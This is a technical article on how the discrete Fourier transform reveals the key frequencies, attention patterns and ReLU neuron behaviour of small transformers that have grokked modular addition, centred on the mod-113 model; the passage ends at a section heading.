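# Discrete Fourier analysis of embeddings and logits in transformers that have grokked modular addition

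## Modular addition, grokking and the discrete Fourier transform

Modular addition is addition that wraps round at a fixed number p, the modulus, as hours wrap round at 12. With p = 113, the sum of 60 and 70 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. Since 2022 researchers have used this operation to study how neural networks learn, by training a small network on part of the addition table and testing it on the rest. The networks often memorise their training examples first and answer unseen ones correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. Networks that generalise represent numbers as waves. A discrete Fourier transform (DFT), which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, usually shows that the computation uses only a few "key frequencies" out of the roughly p/2 available.

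### The task and the mod-113 model

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) analyzed one such network in detail in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. It is a transformer, the architecture used in current language models, but it has only one layer. Its modulus is the prime 113, so we call it "the mod-113 model".

The input consists of three tokens, a, b and "=", and the network must output c = a+b mod 113. The tokens are arbitrary symbols, so nothing in the input indicates that 6 comes after 5. Each token from 0 to 112 has a learned 128-dimensional vector, called its embedding, and these vectors form the embedding matrix W_E. Each position in the input also has a learned vector. Four attention heads, each 32 dimensions wide, carry information from a and b to the position of "=", where a layer of 512 ReLU neurons (the MLP) processes it. A ReLU neuron passes its input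 on if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise.

Two matrices then turn the neuron activations into 113 scores called logits, one for each candidate answer c, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities. Since there is no non-linearity between the two matrices, their product, the neuron-logit map W_L, describes the whole route from neurons to logits. A second path bypasses the neurons, but Nanda and colleagues found that they could ignore it. Setting it to zero left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss from 2.4×10⁻⁷ to 9.1×10⁻⁷, which is still tiny.

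There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs (a, b). The training set holds 30% of them, about 3,830, and the rest form the test set. Training ran for 40,000 epochs, with every training pair in each update, using the AdamW optimiser with learning rate 0.001 and weight decay 1. Weight decay shrinks all weights at every step, so a weight stays far from zero only if it helps lower the loss. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) still uses a one-layer transformer with the same modulus, widths and number of heads.

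### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained two-layer transformers on tables of various binary operations, holding back part of each table. In their most dramatic example, division mod 97 with half the table used for training, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-back pairs hardly changed before step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. The delay grew quickly as the training set shrank. For composing permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the table used for training, each percentage point of data removed added 40–50% to the median time to generalize. Weight decay helped more than any other change they tried and required less than half as much data as most of the alternatives.

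The mod-113 model follows the same course, with test accuracy rising to near 100% after around 10,000 epochs. But grokking depends on the amount of training data and on regularisation. Nanda and colleagues found that the network generalised at once when trained on 60% or more of the pairs, and did not generalise within 40,000 epochs when trained on 10% or 20%. Their networks also failed to grok without weight decay or some other regulariser. This seems to conflict with the division example of Power and colleagues, which used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the sudden loss spikes common in such runs act as an implicit regulariser.

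They speculate that the delay occurs because memorising requires larger weights as the number of training pairs grows, while a general rule does not. With enough pairs, the rule would need smaller weights than memorising, and weight decay would slowly push the network towards it. Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 97 with 20% of the pairs. All five runs grokked, between 30,000 and 76,000 steps after fitting the training set. Across their experiments, weight decay was the setting that mattered most.

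### The Fourier transform over the tokens

Accuracy curves show when a network generalises but not how. For that, one has to look at the learned numbers themselves, and the DFT is a way of arranging them. Write W_E as a table with one row per token. Each of its 128 columns is then a list of p numbers x_0, x_1, …, x_(p−1), and the DFT of such a list is

X_k = (1/√p) · Σ_t x_t · e^(−2πikt/p),  for k = 0, 1, …, p−1.

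The sum runs over the tokens t. Since e^(iθ) = cos θ + i sin θ, the formula multiplies the list by a wave that completes k cycles over the tokens and adds up the products. If the list rises and falls in step with that wave, the products add up to a large X_k; otherwise they mostly cancel. The inverse transform, x_t = (1/√p) · Σ_k X_k · e^(2πikt/p), recovers the list exactly. Many software packages omit the factor 1/√p in the forward direction, which rescales every X_k equally and so doesn't affect which frequencies have the largest coefficients.

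Network weights are real numbers, so a version without complex numbers is often handier. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, set it out for odd p. With w_k = 2πk/p, the building blocks are one constant list, 1/√p, and for each k from 1 to (p−1)/2 the pair

√(2/p) · cos(w_k t)  and  √(2/p) · sin(w_k t).

For p = 113, the Fourier basis consists of a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies. That gives 1 + 2×56 = 113 functions, as many as there are tokens. Multiplying a column by the cosine at frequency k and summing over t gives the coefficient A_k, and doing the same with the sine gives B_k.

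The real version stops at (p−1)/2 because frequencies k and p−k are the same wave when t is a whole number. The angle 2π(p−k)t/p equals 2πt − 2πkt/p, and 2πt is a whole number of turns, so the two cosines agree at every token and the two sines differ only in sign. For the same reason, in the complex version, X_(p−k) is the complex conjugate of X_k for a real list and has the same size. An even p has one extra frequency, p/2, whose wave alternates between +1 and −1.

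The cosine and sine parts at frequency k sum to a single wave, α_k cos(w_k t + φ_k), where the phase φ_k sets the position of the crests. The amplitude α_k is √(2/p) · √(A_k² + B_k²), and the power at frequency k is A_k² + B_k², which equals |X_k|² + |X_(p−k)|². Power does not depend on phase, so columns containing a cosine and a sine of the same frequency and amplitude have identical power spectra. Similarly, cyclically shifting a column by s tokens changes each phase by w_k s but leaves the power at every frequency unchanged.

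The transform also preserves total power, so the squares of the original p numbers add up to the same total as the squared sizes of the p coefficients. This holds because different waves are perpendicular, which Zhao (2026) proves briefly in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Multiplying the wave of frequency k by the conjugate of the wave of frequency j and summing over the tokens gives a geometric series with ratio r = e^(2πi(k−j)/p). When k ≠ j, the sum is (1−r^p)/(1−r), which is zero because r^p = 1. The DFT is therefore a rotation to new axes, which preserves lengths, so one can meaningfully ask what share of a matrix's power lies at a given frequency.

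### An example with p = 7

Suppose there are seven tokens and a column holds cos(2π·2t/7), a wave with two cycles. Its entries for t = 0 to 6 are 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90 and −0.22, and their squares add up to 3.5. The column equals half of e^(2πi·2t/7) plus half of e^(−2πi·2t/7), and the second wave is the same as e^(2πi·5t/7). So X_2 and X_5 each equal (1/√7) · (7/2) ≈ 1.32, with squared size 1.75, and every other coefficient is zero. For k = 1, multiplying the column by cos(2πt/7) gives products that sum to 1 + 2×(−0.14 + 0.20 − 0.56) = 0. The sine products cancel in pairs because the column has the same value at t and 7 − t, while the sine has opposite values.

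If the column is 1 at token 3 and 0 everywhere else, only one term of the sum is nonzero, so X_k = (1/√7) · e^(−2πi·3k/7). Its squared magnitude is 1/7 for every k. Moving the 1 to another token would change only the phases.

| Squared size of X_k | k=0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column is cos(2π·2t/7) | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 0 | 1.75 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Column is 1 at token 3 only | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1 |

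A column that singles out one token spreads its power over all frequencies, and a pure wave puts all of its power at one. Independent random entries centred on zero also give a flat spectrum on average, because the transform is a rotation and keeps their variance equal in every direction. With p = 113, each of the 56 real frequencies would then hold about 2/113 of the power, and any five chosen in advance would hold about 9%. A spectrum with nearly all its power at five frequencies therefore reflects structure in the network rather than an effect of the transform.

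### Two inputs at once

Embeddings depend on one token. Attention weights, neuron activations and logits depend on both a and b, so each of them is a p × p table of values f(a, b). The two-dimensional DFT handles such a table by transforming along a and then along b:

F_(k,l) = (1/p) · Σ_a Σ_b f(a, b) · e^(−2πi(ka+lb)/p).

For the mod-113 model, the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform turns the 12,769 values of a single neuron into 12,769 coefficients, one for each pair of frequencies (k, l). The distribution of power across these pairs shows what the neuron depends on. A function of a alone has power only where l = 0. Any function of a+b mod p has power only on the diagonal k = l. For example, cos(w_k(a+b)) has power only at (k, k) and (p−k, p−k). The wave cos(w_k(a−b)) has power only at (k, p−k) and (p−k, k).

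In the real version, the building blocks are products such as cos(w_k a)·cos(w_l b), and sums and differences become harder to tell apart by eye. Write u for the angle w_k a and v for the angle w_k b. Then

cos(u+v) = cos u · cos v − sin u · sin v

cos(u−v) = cos u · cos v + sin u · sin v

Both use the same two products, and only the sign differs. A plot of power alone can't distinguish them, so an analyst working in the real basis also has to check the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients.

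The method also works for more than two inputs. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) applies a three-dimensional DFT to a transformer that adds three numbers mod 23, and reports waves that are functions of the sum of all three.

### The Fourier multiplication algorithm

A hint of periodic structure was visible from the start. Power and colleagues used t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together, to plot the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition. The numbers formed a ring in which neighbours differed by 8. They did not take a Fourier transform, but with p = 97 a wave of frequency 12 would produce this order, because it completes 96/97 of a cycle every 8 tokens, so numbers that differ by 8 have nearly the same phase.

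The 2023 paper's statement of contributions credits Tom Lieberum with the minimal set-up, a one-layer transformer without LayerNorm, and with finding "surprising periodicity within the model's internals". Neel Nanda then worked out from the weights what the periodic parts did. He published the analysis online in 2022, and the joint paper followed early in 2023.

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues propose, which they call Fourier multiplication, has three steps for each key frequency k:

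1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(w_k a), sin(w_k a), cos(w_k b) and sin(w_k b), where w_k = 2πk/p.
2. The attention heads and neurons multiply these waves together and combine the products into cos(w_k(a+b)) and sin(w_k(a+b)). With u = w_k a and v = w_k b as before, the cosine follows the identity given above, and the sine is sin u · cos v + cos u · sin v.
3. The neuron-logit map W_L scores each candidate c by cos(w_k(a+b))·cos(w_k c) + sin(w_k(a+b))·sin(w_k c), which equals cos(w_k(a+b−c)). The logit for c is a weighted sum of these terms over the key frequencies.

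Geometrically, each number becomes a rotation, and adding two numbers means performing one rotation after the other. Adding p to a+b adds k full turns to the angle, which leaves every cosine and sine unchanged, so the addition is automatically modulo p. The score cos(w_k(a+b−c)) reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer and, if p is prime, for no other c.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, with k = 2 as the only frequency. The right answer is 9 mod 7 = 2. The scores for c = 0 to 6 are −0.90, −0.22, 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62 and 0.62, so the network would choose 2 by a margin of 0.38. With p = 113, a single frequency would give the best wrong answer a score of 0.998, which is why trained networks add up several frequencies. Zhao shows that in the limiting case, an equal sum over every frequency from 0 to p−1, divided by p, gives exactly 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other. A network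 with a few key frequencies approximates that sum.

Most of the difficulty is in step 2, which requires products such as cos(w_k a)·cos(w_k b). An embedding is a lookup table, so it can store any function of a single token, including a wave, and step 3 is a weighted sum of quantities that already exist. Neither operation can produce these products, so they have to come from the non-linear parts of the network. These are the attention heads, which multiply attention weights by the vectors they carry, and the ReLU neurons.

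Squaring a sum multiplies its terms together, so the square of cos(w_k a) + cos(w_k b) contains the cross term 2·cos(w_k a)·cos(w_k b). A ReLU is also nonlinear and has a similar effect. When He and colleagues took a network without attention, trained on addition mod 23, and replaced its ReLUs with squares without retraining, its output was still correct for every pair.

In their algebra for squaring neurons, if the phases are spread so that the unwanted terms cancel, each frequency contributes cos²(w_k(a−b)/2) · cos(w_k(a+b−c)). The second factor is the score from step 3. The first depends on a−b, which the algorithm as stated does not use, and it weakens the signal for some pairs of inputs. So a network could use a few frequencies and answer correctly, yet still depart from step 2.

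Fourier multiplication is therefore a hypothesis about what the weights do, and it can be tested separately at each stage of the network. The embedding and W_L should have their power at the same few frequencies. Neurons should respond to matching frequencies in a and b. The logits should be close to a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a+b−c)). Deleting the key frequencies should ruin the network's answers, while deleting the others should not. Nanda and colleagues ran all these kinds of tests on the mod-113 model, and the hypothesis has since become a standard point of comparison. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), for example, uses it to check whether networks trained under different learning rules learn the same computation.

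## The Fourier spectrum of the embedding and output weights

If a network performs Fourier multiplication, its embedding matrix W_E and its neuron-logit map W_L should have their power at the same few frequencies. This is the easiest part of the hypothesis to check, because it requires only the trained weights.

### How to compute the spectra

In the mod-113 model, W_E has 113 rows, one for each token, and 128 columns. Nanda and colleagues computed its spectrum in three steps:

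1. Apply the DFT to each column, running down the tokens. This turns the token rows into a constant row plus a cosine row and a sine row for each of the 56 frequencies, each 128 numbers long.
2. For each frequency k, square the 256 numbers in its cosine and sine rows, add the squares and take the square root. The result is the norm at frequency k, which is the square root of its power.
3. Plot the norms for k = 1 to 56.

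The norm does not show how a frequency's power is spread over the 128 columns. This omission matters little, because the columns have no fixed meaning. Rotating the embedding space and adjusting the other weights to match would change neither the network's answers nor the spectrum.

W_L has 113 rows, one for each candidate answer c, and 512 columns, one for each neuron. Here the transform is over the answers (the "logit axis") and the norm is over the neurons. The cosine row at frequency k, u_k, has 512 numbers that give how strongly each neuron adds the pattern cos(w_k c) to the logits. The sine row, v_k, does the same for sin(w_k c). Most software returns complex numbers instead. According to the explanatory notes *Neel's Modular Arithmetic Model*, the real part of row k then gives u_k and the imaginary part gives v_k, up to sign and scale.

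Before training, both spectra are nearly flat because the weights are random. Each norm in W_E combines 256 random coefficients, so it typically lies within about 4% of the average, and the largest of the 56 norms would be about 10% above it.

In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tracked the embedding spectrum while training a network without attention on addition modulo 59. The network had a 128-dimensional embedding and an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. All 29 frequencies began at roughly similar strength, but the power at all but three to five of them fell almost to zero. The gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding was large only in about the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps. After that, weight decay was the main influence on the spectrum, and it shrank any frequency that gradient updates did not restore.

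### The spectra of the mod-113 model

After training, W_E has a non-negligible norm at six of the 56 frequencies. Only five of these, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, play a significant part later in the network. W_L has significant norm only at those five.

Nanda and colleagues tested how completely the five frequencies describe W_L by rebuilding the matrix from them:

W_L ≈ Σ_k [cos(w_k)·u_kᵀ + sin(w_k)·v_kᵀ],  for k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52.

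Here cos(w_k) is the vector of 113 values cos(w_k c), so its product with u_kᵀ is a 113 × 512 matrix. The sum uses ten directions in neuron space, two for each frequency, although a matrix of this shape could have up to 113 independent directions. The norm of the residual (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is under 0.55% of the norm of W_L. Power is the square of the norm, so the residual holds at most about 0.003% of the power.

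The fit is close enough to leave little doubt about how the network encodes its candidate answers, but it doesn't show how the neurons compute a+b.

### Reading the key frequencies from W_L

For their other networks, Nanda and colleagues applied the DFT to W_L and took the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients" as the key frequencies. There is a good algebraic reason to prefer W_L to W_E. If we ignore the small path that bypasses the neurons, the logits are W_L times the vector of neuron activations, MLP(a, b). Applying the DFT over c to both sides shows that the logits contain cos(w_k c) with strength u_k·MLP(a, b) and sin(w_k c) with strength v_k·MLP(a, b). If u_k and v_k are zero, no input can produce a wave of frequency k in the logits.

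W_E can contain a frequency that has no effect through the later weights, as the sixth frequency of the mod-113 model shows. A large norm in W_L doesn't prove that the model uses a frequency either, because the strength of the wave in the logits also depends on the activations. Confirming that the model uses a frequency requires deleting it and checking whether the loss rises.

Which norms count as nontrivial is a judgement. Any reasonable threshold would select the same five frequencies in the mod-113 model, but the choice matters more when the norms fall off gradually. For one-layer transformers with p = 97, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, count a cosine row as strong if its norm is more than half that of the largest cosine row, and apply the same rule to the sine rows. The Fourier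 Frequency Density is the share of all rows that pass. If four frequencies are strong in both cosine and sine, 8 of the 96 rows pass and the density is about 0.08.

The rule is reproducible, but the factor of one half is a choice. The rule would exclude a frequency with 40% of the largest norm, even if the network needed that frequency.

The multiplication networks of Furuta and colleagues serve as a control. They used all frequencies about equally in both W_E and W_L, while the networks trained on addition had sparse embeddings. Multiplication still has periodic structure. AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* that multiplying the non-zero numbers mod a prime p has the same structure as adding mod p−1. If each number is written as a power of a suitable base, multiplying the numbers adds their exponents. With p = 7 and base 3,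 the successive powers mod 7 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5.

A wave over the exponents looks different when the tokens are in their usual order. For example, the wave that alternates between +1 and −1 along the list of powers is +1 at tokens 1, 2 and 4 and −1 at tokens 3, 5 and 6. If we set it to 0 at token 0, its DFT over the tokens has squared size 1 at every k from 1 to 6. A sparse spectrum therefore depends on listing the tokens in an order that suits the operation, as the usual order does for addition.

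### Gini coefficients

To compare many networks, Nanda and colleagues summarised each spectrum by the Gini coefficient of its norms. Sort the N norms from the smallest, x_1, to the largest, x_N. The coefficient is then

G = 2·(Σ_i i·x_i) / (N·Σ_i x_i) − (N+1)/N.

If all norms are equal, G = 0. If m of them are equal and nonzero and the rest are zero, G = 1 − m/N. Five equal frequencies out of 56 would therefore give 0.91. A random W_E of the size used here would give about 0.03.

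The table shows the ranges for 27 networks that generalised. The modulus is 113 unless the table gives another, and all networks have one layer except those in the second row.

| Networks | Number | Gini of W_E | Gini of W_L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay, 40–90% of pairs in training | 6 | 0.62–0.80 | 0.77–0.91 |
| Weight decay, two layers | 5 | 0.55–0.68 | 0.71–0.80 |
| Weight decay, p = 53 | 5 | 0.56–0.67 | 0.68–0.80 |
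| Weight decay, p = 109 | 5 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.82–0.86 |
| Dropout, rate 0.2 | 3 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.45–0.46 |
| Dropout, rate 0.5 | 3 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.49–0.56 |

With weight decay, the coefficients range from 0.55 to 0.80 for W_E and from 0.68 to 0.91 for W_L. W_L is more concentrated than W_E in all 27 networks, which is another reason to read the key frequencies from it. Comparisons between moduli need care because a smaller p has fewer frequencies. Three equal frequencies give 0.88 with p = 53, which has 26 frequencies, and 0.95 with p = 113.

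The coefficient is also very sensitive to a faint background because it uses norms rather than powers. If four frequencies have norm 1 and the other 52 have norm 0.01, G is 0.81. If the background norm rises to 0.2, G falls to 0.21, although the four frequencies still hold about two thirds of the power. A low coefficient can therefore occur when there are a few strong frequencies and a broad background, so the full spectrum is more informative than the coefficient.

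Nanda and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, instead of weight decay. They describe the resulting embedding and unembedding matrices as not sparse, and suggest as reasons that the networks needed more training and that dropout favours redundancy. A simpler possibility is that, without weight decay, little removes the random noise left over from initialisation.

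This explanation fits a result from Ding and colleagues, whose network kept all frequencies when trained without weight decay, though it also failed to generalise. Two of the networks with dropout rate 0.5 reached a test loss below 10⁻⁸, lower than that of any network in the table trained with weight decay. Their embeddings had coefficients of only 0.25 and 0.26, so a low loss does not require a sparse W_E.

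In the mod-113 model, both coefficients stayed fairly flat while the network memorised its training pairs, until about epoch 1,400. They rose sharply between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when test loss fell and weight decay removed the rest of the memorised solution. Four other runs showed the same pattern, with a slow rise before the sharp one.

### Transformers and MLPs at p = 97

Manir and Rupa measured the share of embedding power in the five strongest frequencies for three networks after grokking. The share was 98.5% for a one-layer transformer, 74.7% for an MLP with GELU neurons (a smooth relative of ReLU) and 75.6% for an MLP with ReLU neurons. In a random embedding, five frequencies chosen in advance would hold about 10% of the power, so all three spectra are far from flat.

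The gap between the transformer and the MLPs is harder to interpret. Manir and Rupa suggest that self-attention promotes sparsity, but they trained only one network of each kind, all with seed 0. They also trained the transformer using AdamW with weight decay 5, and the MLPs using gradient descent with momentum and far weaker weight decay. The stronger weight decay could produce the same gap by removing more of the unused frequencies, even if attention had no effect.

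The transformer's five frequencies are 0, 16, 29, 32 and 34. Frequency 0 is the average of all the embeddings, which is the same for every token and so doesn't help identify the number a token stands for. Manir and Rupa link it to their transformer's averaging over its two input positions. The 98.5% therefore covers four waves and a constant, while the MLP figures cover five waves.

The two MLPs share frequencies 6 and 21, which Manir and Rupa interpret as a sign of a common solution. Two random sets of five frequencies out of 48 would share at least two about 8% of the time, so the overlap is weak evidence. Their analysis covers only W_E and does not show whether the later layers of the MLPs use the remaining quarter of the power.

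### Principal components and the DFT

Principal component analysis (PCA) is another common way to look for circles in embeddings. It finds the direction along which the token vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting two components against each other often shows the tokens on a ring, but sometimes shows a loop with crossings or a bent curve.

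McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues explained these shapes in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) by applying the DFT to the components themselves. In a network trained on addition mod 91, the first two components had frequency 35, the next two had 8, and the fifth and sixth had 25. Two components with the same frequency formed a circle when plotted against each other, and two with different frequencies formed a Lissajous curve.

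The case p = 7 shows why. If token t has coordinates x = cos(2πt/7) and y = cos(2π·2t/7), every token lies on the parabola y = 2x² − 1, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1. Tokens t and 7 − t land on the same point, so the plot has only four distinct points. Each coordinate is a regular wave in t, and the odd shape comes only from plotting the two cosines against each other.

PCA ranks directions by variance and does not use token order, so the cosine and sine of one frequency may not end up next to each other. If two frequencies have equal power, PCA can mix them within a single component. The DFT pairs the cosine and sine of each frequency in advance. Ding and colleagues compared the two methods on one embedding and concluded that the principal components only loosely approximate the Fourier circles.

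When p is composite, the tokens on a circle can fall into clusters. In the mod-91 network, the circle for frequency 35 consists of 13 clusters of seven tokens each, because 35 and 91 share the factor 7 and the wave therefore takes only 13 distinct positions.

### Rotations and their projections

Nanda and colleagues describe the embedding as mapping each number to a rotation. A rotation by the angle w_k t is a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (cos w_k t, −sin w_k t) and (sin w_k t, cos w_k t). McCracken and colleagues argue that embeddings contain scaled projections of such rotations and not the matrices themselves. Rotating the point (1, 0) gives (cos w_k t, sin w_k t), and projecting this onto a line at angle φ and multiplying by α gives

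α·(cos w_k t · cos φ + sin w_k t · sin φ) = α·cos(w_k t − φ).

This is a wave with its own amplitude and phase, whereas the entries of a rotation matrix have amplitude 1 and only a few fixed phases. In networks trained with small batches, McCracken and colleagues found embedding weights as large as 2, with about 5% outside the range from −1 to 1. The size of the weights alone proves little, since a network can enlarge its embeddings and shrink the next weights to compensate. Their finding that neurons with the same frequency have many different phases is stronger evidence.

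The two descriptions are still close, because two projections with different phases are enough to recover the whole rotation. Given cos x and cos(x − φ), one can compute

sin x = (cos(x − φ) − cos φ · cos x) / sin φ,

provided that sin φ is not zero. This is a weighted sum, which the next layer can carry out. An embedding that contains many projections therefore holds the same information as the cosine and sine in step 1 of Fourier multiplication.

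A power spectrum does not show whether the columns of W_E have different phases. If every column were a multiple of cos(w_k t), the spectrum would have a clean peak at k, but tokens 3 and 110 would have identical embeddings and the network could not distinguish them. Ruling this out requires checking that the cosine and sine rows at frequency k point in different directions. Comparing their lengths is not enough, because if every column had a phase of 45°, the rows would have equal length but still point in the same direction.

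### Frozen random embeddings

Ding and colleagues also tested whether a network needs to learn its embedding. With p = 59, they fixed W_E at its random initial values, trained only the MLP, and varied the embedding dimension d. Test loss was much lower when d was above 59 than when it was just below.

They explain this by counting equations. To extract a perfect circle of frequency k, the next layer needs one direction whose dot product with the embedding of each token t is cos(w_k t), and another that gives sin(w_k t). That makes 2p equations in 2d unknowns. When d is at least p and the embeddings are random, a solution exists for every frequency with probability one. When d is smaller, an exact solution generally does not exist.

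Below the threshold, networks with d up to 20 had lower loss after 10,000 steps than those with d between 20 and 59. Ding and colleagues speculate that the smallest networks can still learn useful features, while the mid-sized ones don't learn them and have too few dimensions to do without them.

The count also applies to the mod-113 model, whose 128 dimensions exceed its 113 tokens. Even before training, some choice of plane would have shown a perfect circle in its embedding for each frequency. A plot of a circle is therefore weak evidence of learning if the analyst is free to choose the plane. Concentration of power at a few frequencies is much better evidence.

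Learning the embedding still seems to help. AlquBoj and colleagues report that frozen embeddings made their MLPs converge slowly, which they attribute to limited flexibility. Both experiments used MLPs, so they do not establish how a transformer would perform, but they show that at least some networks can learn modular addition without a sparse W_E. In such a network, the waves can first appear in the product of the embedding and the first-layer weights, and a DFT of W_E alone would miss them.

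## The Fourier spectrum of attention and neuron activations

Only the attention heads and the ReLU neurons can compute the products required in step 2 of Fourier multiplication, and the two-dimensional DFT of their activations shows where this happens. A wave in a alone has power at (k, 0), a wave in b alone at (0, k), a wave in a+b at (k, k), and a wave in a−b at (k, p−k).

### Attention patterns in the mod-113 model

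At the position of "=", an attention head gives a weight to each of the three tokens. The weights add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of three "value vectors", one for each token. Nanda and colleagues found that "=" itself receives a weight of only 0.1% to 0.4% on average. The weights on a and b therefore sum to almost exactly 1, and the weight on a describes the whole pattern. For every head it is close to

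0.5 + α·(cos(w_k a) − cos(w_k b)) + β·(sin(w_k a) − sin(w_k b)),

with a single frequency k:

| Head | Frequency k | α | β | FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 99.0% |
| 1 | 42 | 0.27 | −0.04 | 98.5% |
| 2 | 52 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 99.1% |
| 3 | 42 | −0.26 | 0.04 | 97.9% |

FVE is the fraction of variance explained, the share of a quantity's variation that a fitted formula reproduces.

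The formula follows from how a head computes its weights. The head first gives each token a score that depends on that token and the current one. The current token is always "=", so the scores form a lookup table with one entry for each number. A single wave explains between 92% and 99% of the variance of each head's table. The head then applies a softmax, which for two scores is a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) of their difference, so the weights are both 0.5 when a = b.

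The differences run from about −5 to 5. A sigmoid curves considerably over this range, but a straight line still explains 97.5% of the variance. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the best-fitting line, test loss fell slightly, from 2.41×10⁻⁷ to 2.12×10⁻⁷.

The pattern itself contains no products, because it is a function of a minus the same function of b. The products appear when the head multiplies its weights by the value vectors. Write the weight on a as 0.5 + g(a) − g(b) and the value vectors as V(a) and V(b). The head's output is then

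½·(V(a) + V(b)) + (g(a) − g(b))·(V(a) − V(b)).

With u = w_k a and v = w_k b as before, suppose that g(a) is γ·cos u and that one coordinate of V(a) is sin u. In that coordinate the second part becomes

γ·(cos u − cos v)·(sin u − sin v) = γ·(½ sin 2u + ½ sin 2v − sin(u+v)).

The last term is a wave in a+b. A coordinate that holds cos u gives cos(u+v) too, but together with an equally strong cos(u−v).

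This works only if the value vectors contain the same frequency as the attention pattern. In heads 0 and 2 they contain almost nothing else, so these heads multiply waves at frequencies 35 and 52. Heads 1 and 3 have nearly identical value vectors, which contain all five key frequencies, but nearly opposite coefficients α and β. When the network adds their outputs, the products cancel and about V(a) + V(b) remains, so the two heads amplify the original waves. Nanda and colleagues speculate that weight decay keeps the embedding small and that the network uses two heads to compensate for its small size.

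The heads therefore supply hardly any products at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so the neurons must compute them. The neurons still depend on the heads for information about the pair, because the connection that bypasses attention carries only the vector of "=", which is the same for every pair. Setting the output of the heads to zero raised the loss to 24.3, above the 4.7 of a uniform guess.

### Single-frequency neurons and their clusters

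The activation of a neuron is visibly periodic. In the mod-113 model, for example, neuron 0's activation repeats with frequency 42 in both a and b. To check this for the whole layer, Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with a weighted sum of cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v and products of two of these (a degree-2 polynomial) at one key frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. It is unclear from this count whether the other 79 neurons mix several frequencies or fit one frequency less well.

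They then sorted the 433 neurons into clusters by best-fitting frequency and examined each cluster's columns of W_L. Apart from negligible remainders, the 44 neurons of frequency 14 contribute only cos(w_14 c) and sin(w_14 c) to the logits. The other clusters do the same at their own frequencies, so each key frequency has its own group of neurons from input to output. Replacing the neurons with their fitted polynomials barely changed the loss, so the fits seem to capture what matters for the task.

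The fits describe the output of these neurons but do not explain it. A ReLU only sets negative values to zero, and it isn't obvious why this should turn waves in a and b into a wave in a+b.

### How a ReLU produces a wave in a+b

Consider a neuron whose input is one wave in a plus one wave in b, with the same frequency, amplitude and phase. A standard identity turns the sum into a product:

cos(w_k a + φ) + cos(w_k b + φ) = 2·cos(w_k(a−b)/2)·cos(w_k(a+b)/2 + φ).

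If D is the first cosine on the right and θ is the angle in the second, the input is 2D·cos θ. D is fixed for a given difference a−b, and ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive c. The output is therefore 2|D|·ReLU(cos θ) when D is positive and 2|D|·ReLU(−cos θ) when D is negative.

A cosine with its negative half cut off has a known Fourier series:

ReLU(cos θ) = 1/π + (1/2)·cos θ + (2/3π)·cos 2θ − (2/15π)·cos 4θ + …

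The third term matters most because 2θ = w_k(a+b) + 2φ. The ReLU doubles the angle, so the term contains w_k(a+b), where the input contained only half of that. If D is negative, only the cos θ term changes sign, so the wave in a+b is the same whether D is positive or negative. Its strength is proportional to |D|.

The other terms do not disappear. A ReLU is the average of its input and the absolute value of its input, ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, and the linear half x/2 passes the original waves straight through. Expanding |D| in a−b as well gives the full two-dimensional spectrum. The table shows how the variance divides up when p is large, with the result of squaring the input for comparison:

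| Component | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | After squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate waves in a and b, frequency k | 100% | 74.5% | 0% |
| Wave in a+b, frequency k | 0% | 10.9% | 40% |
| Wave in a−b, frequency k | 0% | 10.9% | 40% |
| Separate waves in a and b, frequency 2k | 0% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Everything else | 0% | 1.4% | 0% |

A neuron's spectrum thus depends on whether one measures it before or after the ReLU. The input has power only at (k, 0) and (0, k), so a one-dimensional wave in each variable describes it completely. The output also has power at (k, k) and (k, p−k). McCracken and colleagues found plain sums of waves, while Nanda and colleagues needed polynomials of degree 2, but these results are compatible because the first group fitted inputs and the second fitted outputs.

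A degree-2 polynomial covers the first four rows of the table, which account for 98.6% of the variance of an ideal neuron. Nanda and colleagues use a more lenient threshold of 85%, which includes neurons that differ noticeably from the ideal. We would expect some difference in the mod-113 model, because heads 0 and 2 already produce products at frequencies 35 and 52 before the ReLU.

Even in an ideal neuron, only about a ninth of the variance comes from the wave the algorithm uses. The rest has to cancel out when the network adds up many neurons.

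### Many neurons as an approximate integral
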